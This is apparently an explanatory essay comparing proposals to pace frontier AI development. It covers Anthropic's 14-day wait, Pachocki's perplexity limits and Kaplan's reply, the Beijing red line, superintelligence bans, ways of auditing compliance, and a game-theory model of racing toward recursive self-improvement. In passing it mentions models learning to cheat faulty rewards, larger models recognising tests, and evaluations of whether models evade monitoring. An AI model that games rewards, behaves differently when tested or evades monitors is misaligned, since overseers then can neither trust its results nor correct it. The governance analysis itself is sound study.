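The last column of the table uses a much stricter rule from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The rule would allow only models trained at least nine months ago to do or assist AI research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule.

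| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

If a successor takes 180 days to build, Anthropic's 14-day rule reduces the number of generations built in a given period by 7%, and a 90-day wait reduces it by a third. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the same waits reduce it by 58% and 90%. A wait would therefore slow development a little now but a lot in a fast feedback loop. The fixed human share of research in the growth model has a similar effect.

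Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop RSI six generations after it takes off. The rule would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same calculation, the legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures are generous because they assume that progress stops during each wait, when people and older models would keep working.

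The formula also counts generations without accounting for the size of each improvement. Four generations multiply a model's ability by 16 if each doubles it, and by 256 if each quadruples it. A company limited to four generations a year has a reason to make each improvement larger, and larger improvements are harder to test.

A company might also avoid the wait by taking small steps. Suppose the rule covers only models at least 20% more capable than the one before. Ten successive improvements of 5% would compound to a 63% gain without triggering a wait. annawang's version would prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the fourth model in the series would trigger the rule.

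### Anthropic's delay to its next model

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company says that no incident prompted the delay, and that it will extend it if its safety and security work isn't ready. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

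A six-week waiting period at one stage can delay the overall work by far less than six weeks, because researchers and computers can do other useful work in the meantime. For example, when OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, other models used most of the computing power that Astra lost.

The stated purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment, and 18,000 repairs may still be worthwhile even if the next model arrives almost on time. But the delay is weak evidence that the company has slowed down.

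### Pachocki's capability limits

A waiting period restricts which models may do research, but it doesn't limit what people and older models can achieve without the newest one. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki proposed a capability limit that would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

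To measure the level, Pachocki wants to use perplexity, together with other measurements. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

*L* = −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*(each token, given the text before it)

A token is a word or part of a word, and *N* is the number of tokens in the test. A lower *L* is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have an *L* of 0.99, and one that gave each of them 50% would have an *L* of 0.69.

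OpenAI measures this mainly on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, probably too fast for alignment and monitoring to keep up.

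The limit would end when researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki hasn't given a figure for the first limit. In September, he had written that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that enforcing safety standards would require broader action, including international coordination.

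The *L* scale is hard to use for setting a limit. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so *L* has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, and so does going from 0.70 to 0.68. The second drop is a quarter of the size but may matter as much, and small mistakes in measurement could hide it.

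Companies also use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test set and tokens, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who in 2025 called the decision to let AI train itself the "ultimate risk", answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity of the model it started from.

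IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

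Kaplan also warns that companies would learn to game perplexity once a rule depended on it. If a rule limited only pretraining, they might rely more on RL, the stage in which faulty rewards have taught models to cheat.

He is less convinced than Pachocki that better pretraining makes alignment harder to check. In recent Anthropic tests, automated misalignment scores fell as models got bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But the larger models may also be better at recognising a test, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

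He would combine scores on capability benchmarks after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model can work on its successor.

The figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone. But Pachocki had already listed RL among perplexity's weaknesses and asked for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree more about which number should come first than about the aim. Neither they nor Amodei has said what score should stop a training run. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The statement contained no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, as Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

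### The Beijing statement

A rule can also specify who must approve an improvement. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The restriction also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.

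How much control an approval rule gives people depends on what they have to approve. Researchers approved the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment but none of the 80 new agents it produced. If approving the experiment is enough, the rule permits nearly all the self-teaching that a company starts on purpose. If a person had to approve every change, the rule would have forbidden even AlphaGo Zero, which automatically replaced its best network whenever a new one won enough games. A practical rule would have to name the steps that need approval, such as using a new model to develop its successor.

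The word "assistance" makes the rule stricter than one requiring only approval. If AI does all the work and a person signs off at the end, the person has approved the work but hardly assisted with it. The rule also covers what a system is able to do, so an instruction to ask first would not be enough if the system could ignore it. Developers would need to keep the computing power or permissions for training out of its reach.

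The statement is not binding, but it is evidence that scientists from China and the West could agree on a limit to self-improvement. Agreement was easier in 2024, when no company was close to crossing that limit.

### Bans on superintelligence

People who think that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely want to stop its development. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban until the public strongly supports development and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement does not bind its signatories, so other campaigners have turned to law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put the idea of a ban into a bill.

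The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted an international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The countries would track AI chips to check that everyone complied. The ban would last until AI development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

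This limit is very strict. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer, but 10²⁶ is a hundred times the draft's limit. Given his figure, a limit on computing power can also be too loose, because a very capable model could fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

Any fixed limit of this kind weakens as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run at the limit after four years would achieve what today takes 81 times as much computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence. Research is harder to monitor than chips, because a few people can develop an idea without a data centre until they want to test it at scale.

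| Design | What it forbids | Who decides | What lifts it | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait | Using its new frontier models for capabilities research | Anthropic | 14 days | Adopted as an experiment |
| Amodei's legal wait | The same, at every frontier company | A qualified agency | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency extends it | Proposal |
| Pachocki's limits | Training beyond an agreed capability | Developers, by agreement | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Proposal without a figure |
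| Beijing red line | Self-improvement without human approval and assistance | The people who approve | Their approval and assistance | Non-binding statement |
| Draft agreement | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | A coalition of countries | Safe conditions for development | Draft by a nonprofit |

### Checking that a company has waited

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's promises. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for its training run, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Amodei's essay doesn't name anyone who will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

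Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who he argues can see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own rules, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

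annawang suggests a check that reveals fewer secrets. The company would compute a "hash" of each new model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one of its parameters, and file it with an auditor. The wait would begin on the filing date, so the company couldn't later claim an earlier one.

An auditor would also need records of which model ran each research job, because a hash can't show how a company uses a model, and the company could use one it never filed. Companies can produce these records fairly easily, since their computers have to load a particular model to run it. An auditor could pick 200 capabilities jobs at random and check each model's hash against the list. If 2% of jobs broke the rule, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

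### What counts as safety work

The exemption for safety research is harder to police, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Suppose a new model spends its first two weeks finding training environments that reward cheating. Fixing those environments reduces misalignment, but it also helps the next model learn more from each task. Anthropic would decide for itself whether this is safety work. Tech Trenches considers that a serious loophole, and quotes Amodei's own remark that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

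Amodei says an outside evaluator could judge the doubtful cases. A narrower exemption would leave fewer of them. Under annawang's rule, a company could test the new model's safety during the wait but couldn't use it for any other internal work, even safety research. In an emergency, an auditor could release one model for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

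The narrower rule would hold back safety research, since Anthropic's alignment agents do better work when they run on better models. A compromise would be to let the new model do safety research immediately but keep its results out of the next model's training until the waiting period ended. The company would lose little useful research and would have less reason to label capabilities work as safety research.

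### Rivals, small companies and lost benefits

Any company that waits could fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If waiting periods delayed every American generation by a full 90 days and didn't delay Chinese models at all, two to four generations would use up that lead. This is close to the worst case, because older models would keep working during the wait, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from.

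Amodei would protect the US lead over China by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of models. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and that fear of China isn't a strong reason to reject a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, President Trump rejected it and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to limit the pace of AI development.

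Rules may also protect the companies that propose them. Anthropic had just gone public in an $81 billion offering, and Tech Trenches argues that it can pay for testing and evaluators and get through a long wait more easily than a new competitor can. The law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so this objection applies mainly to a newcomer that has almost caught up. But the wait itself probably sets the leader back most, because a follower can copy what others have already found.

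Anthropic's lobbying gives another reason for caution. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. In his November essay, Amodei instead asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed. Legislators can support the essay's version without trusting the company's motives, but they should check that the text of any bill matches it.

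The strongest objection to long delays is that they postpone benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A waiting period like his limits the delay to these benefits because it restricts only research on more capable AI. Doctors and biologists could use the new model during the wait if the company released it. A ban would also postpone whatever later models could have done.

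A rough calculation can compare the benefits lost to a delay with the risk it reduces. Suppose a one-year delay means losing one year of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe would mean losing 50. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 50, or two percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The calculation leaves out the lives lost in a catastrophe, and counting them would make an even smaller reduction worthwhile. The case for delay also depends entirely on people using the year to make AI safer.

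### Two players and one decision

Even companies that agree on the risks may not hold back if they expect others to go ahead. Conitzer studies this with a simple game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts it gets a benefit of 1, and every RSI project causes expected damage *r* to both players. If the risks add up, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's first:

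| | B starts RSI | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts RSI | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A holds back | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Starting RSI changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does, so each does better to start if *r* is below 1 and to hold back if *r* is above 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above one half. Conitzer works through three values of *r*.

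| Damage *r* | Both start | Only one starts (starter, other) | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each |

At *r* = 1/4, both players start and are better off for it. At 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting, yet both would be better off if neither did. At 3/2, each player does better by not starting, even if the other starts.

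However, the risks of separate projects may not be additive. If either every RSI process would end in catastrophe or none would, a second project adds no danger, and the total damage is *r* whether one player starts or both do. With *r* = 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by holding back, so it joins. If the rival holds back, the player gets −1/2 by starting and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. Both players starting and both holding back are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

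Conitzer compares this to two people who rent halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well too, since the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. He thinks people could end up in the bad equilibrium out of habit, because AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous projects.

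The two versions of the game require different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1/4 by secretly breaking an agreement to hold back, so the agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, a player that trusts its neighbour has no reason to cheat, so reliable inspection might be enough.

The greater the damage, the less a player needs to trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. If a player thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of −(1 − *q*)*r*, compared with 1 − *r* for starting. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above 1/*r*. At *r* = 3/2, the player has to be more than 67% sure that its rival will hold back. At *r* = 10, it only has to be more than 10% sure. A company that thinks RSI would be overwhelmingly harmful therefore can't justify going ahead just by saying that its rivals probably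 will.

Conitzer thinks the real situation falls between the two versions. If a second project adds half as much danger as the first, there are two equilibria when *r* is between 1 and 2, and when *r* is above 2, each player should hold back regardless of what the other does.

The game leaves out a lot. It gives both players the same estimate of the damage, although much of the real dispute is about what that estimate should be. It also treats RSI as a single decision, and a player that holds back can't benefit from the other's AI or suffer from the other's power over it.

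### From beliefs to rules

The game's most important simplification is that the risk, *r*, never changes. Amodei argues for a wait because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. If a year of work lowered *r* from 3/4 to 1/4, two companies that would have harmed each other by starting recursive self-improvement now could both gain by starting later. A wait makes sense to someone who believes careful work can lower the risk and expects testing to reveal the important faults within weeks or months, but someone who thinks the risk is already small has little reason to accept even a short wait.

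Pachocki's approach suits people who doubt that understanding will improve on schedule, because it depends on reaching a milestone, while a date would arrive whether or not understanding had improved. It also suits people who think the danger comes from capability, regardless of whether people or AI did the research. They have to believe that someone can measure capability well enough to stop in time, though Kaplan's figures give reason to doubt that a single number is enough.

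The Beijing rule appeals to those who think people should keep the decision even if AI would make it well. It protects people only while the person who approves a proposal can understand it. A ban is the consistent choice for anyone who expects approvers to lose that understanding before a superintelligence is safe, or who thinks tests can't reveal what such a system would do.

Whether a company should act alone then depends on how it expects its rivals to behave. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop without waiting for its rivals, because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Amodei will accept a 14-day wait for Anthropic alone, but wants a law to bind its competitors before it waits 60 to 90 days. His position is reasonable if the risk is moderate and a careful company in the lead makes the others safer. It is much harder to defend if *r* is well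 above 1, because Anthropic would then be better off holding back even with little confidence that OpenAI would do the same.
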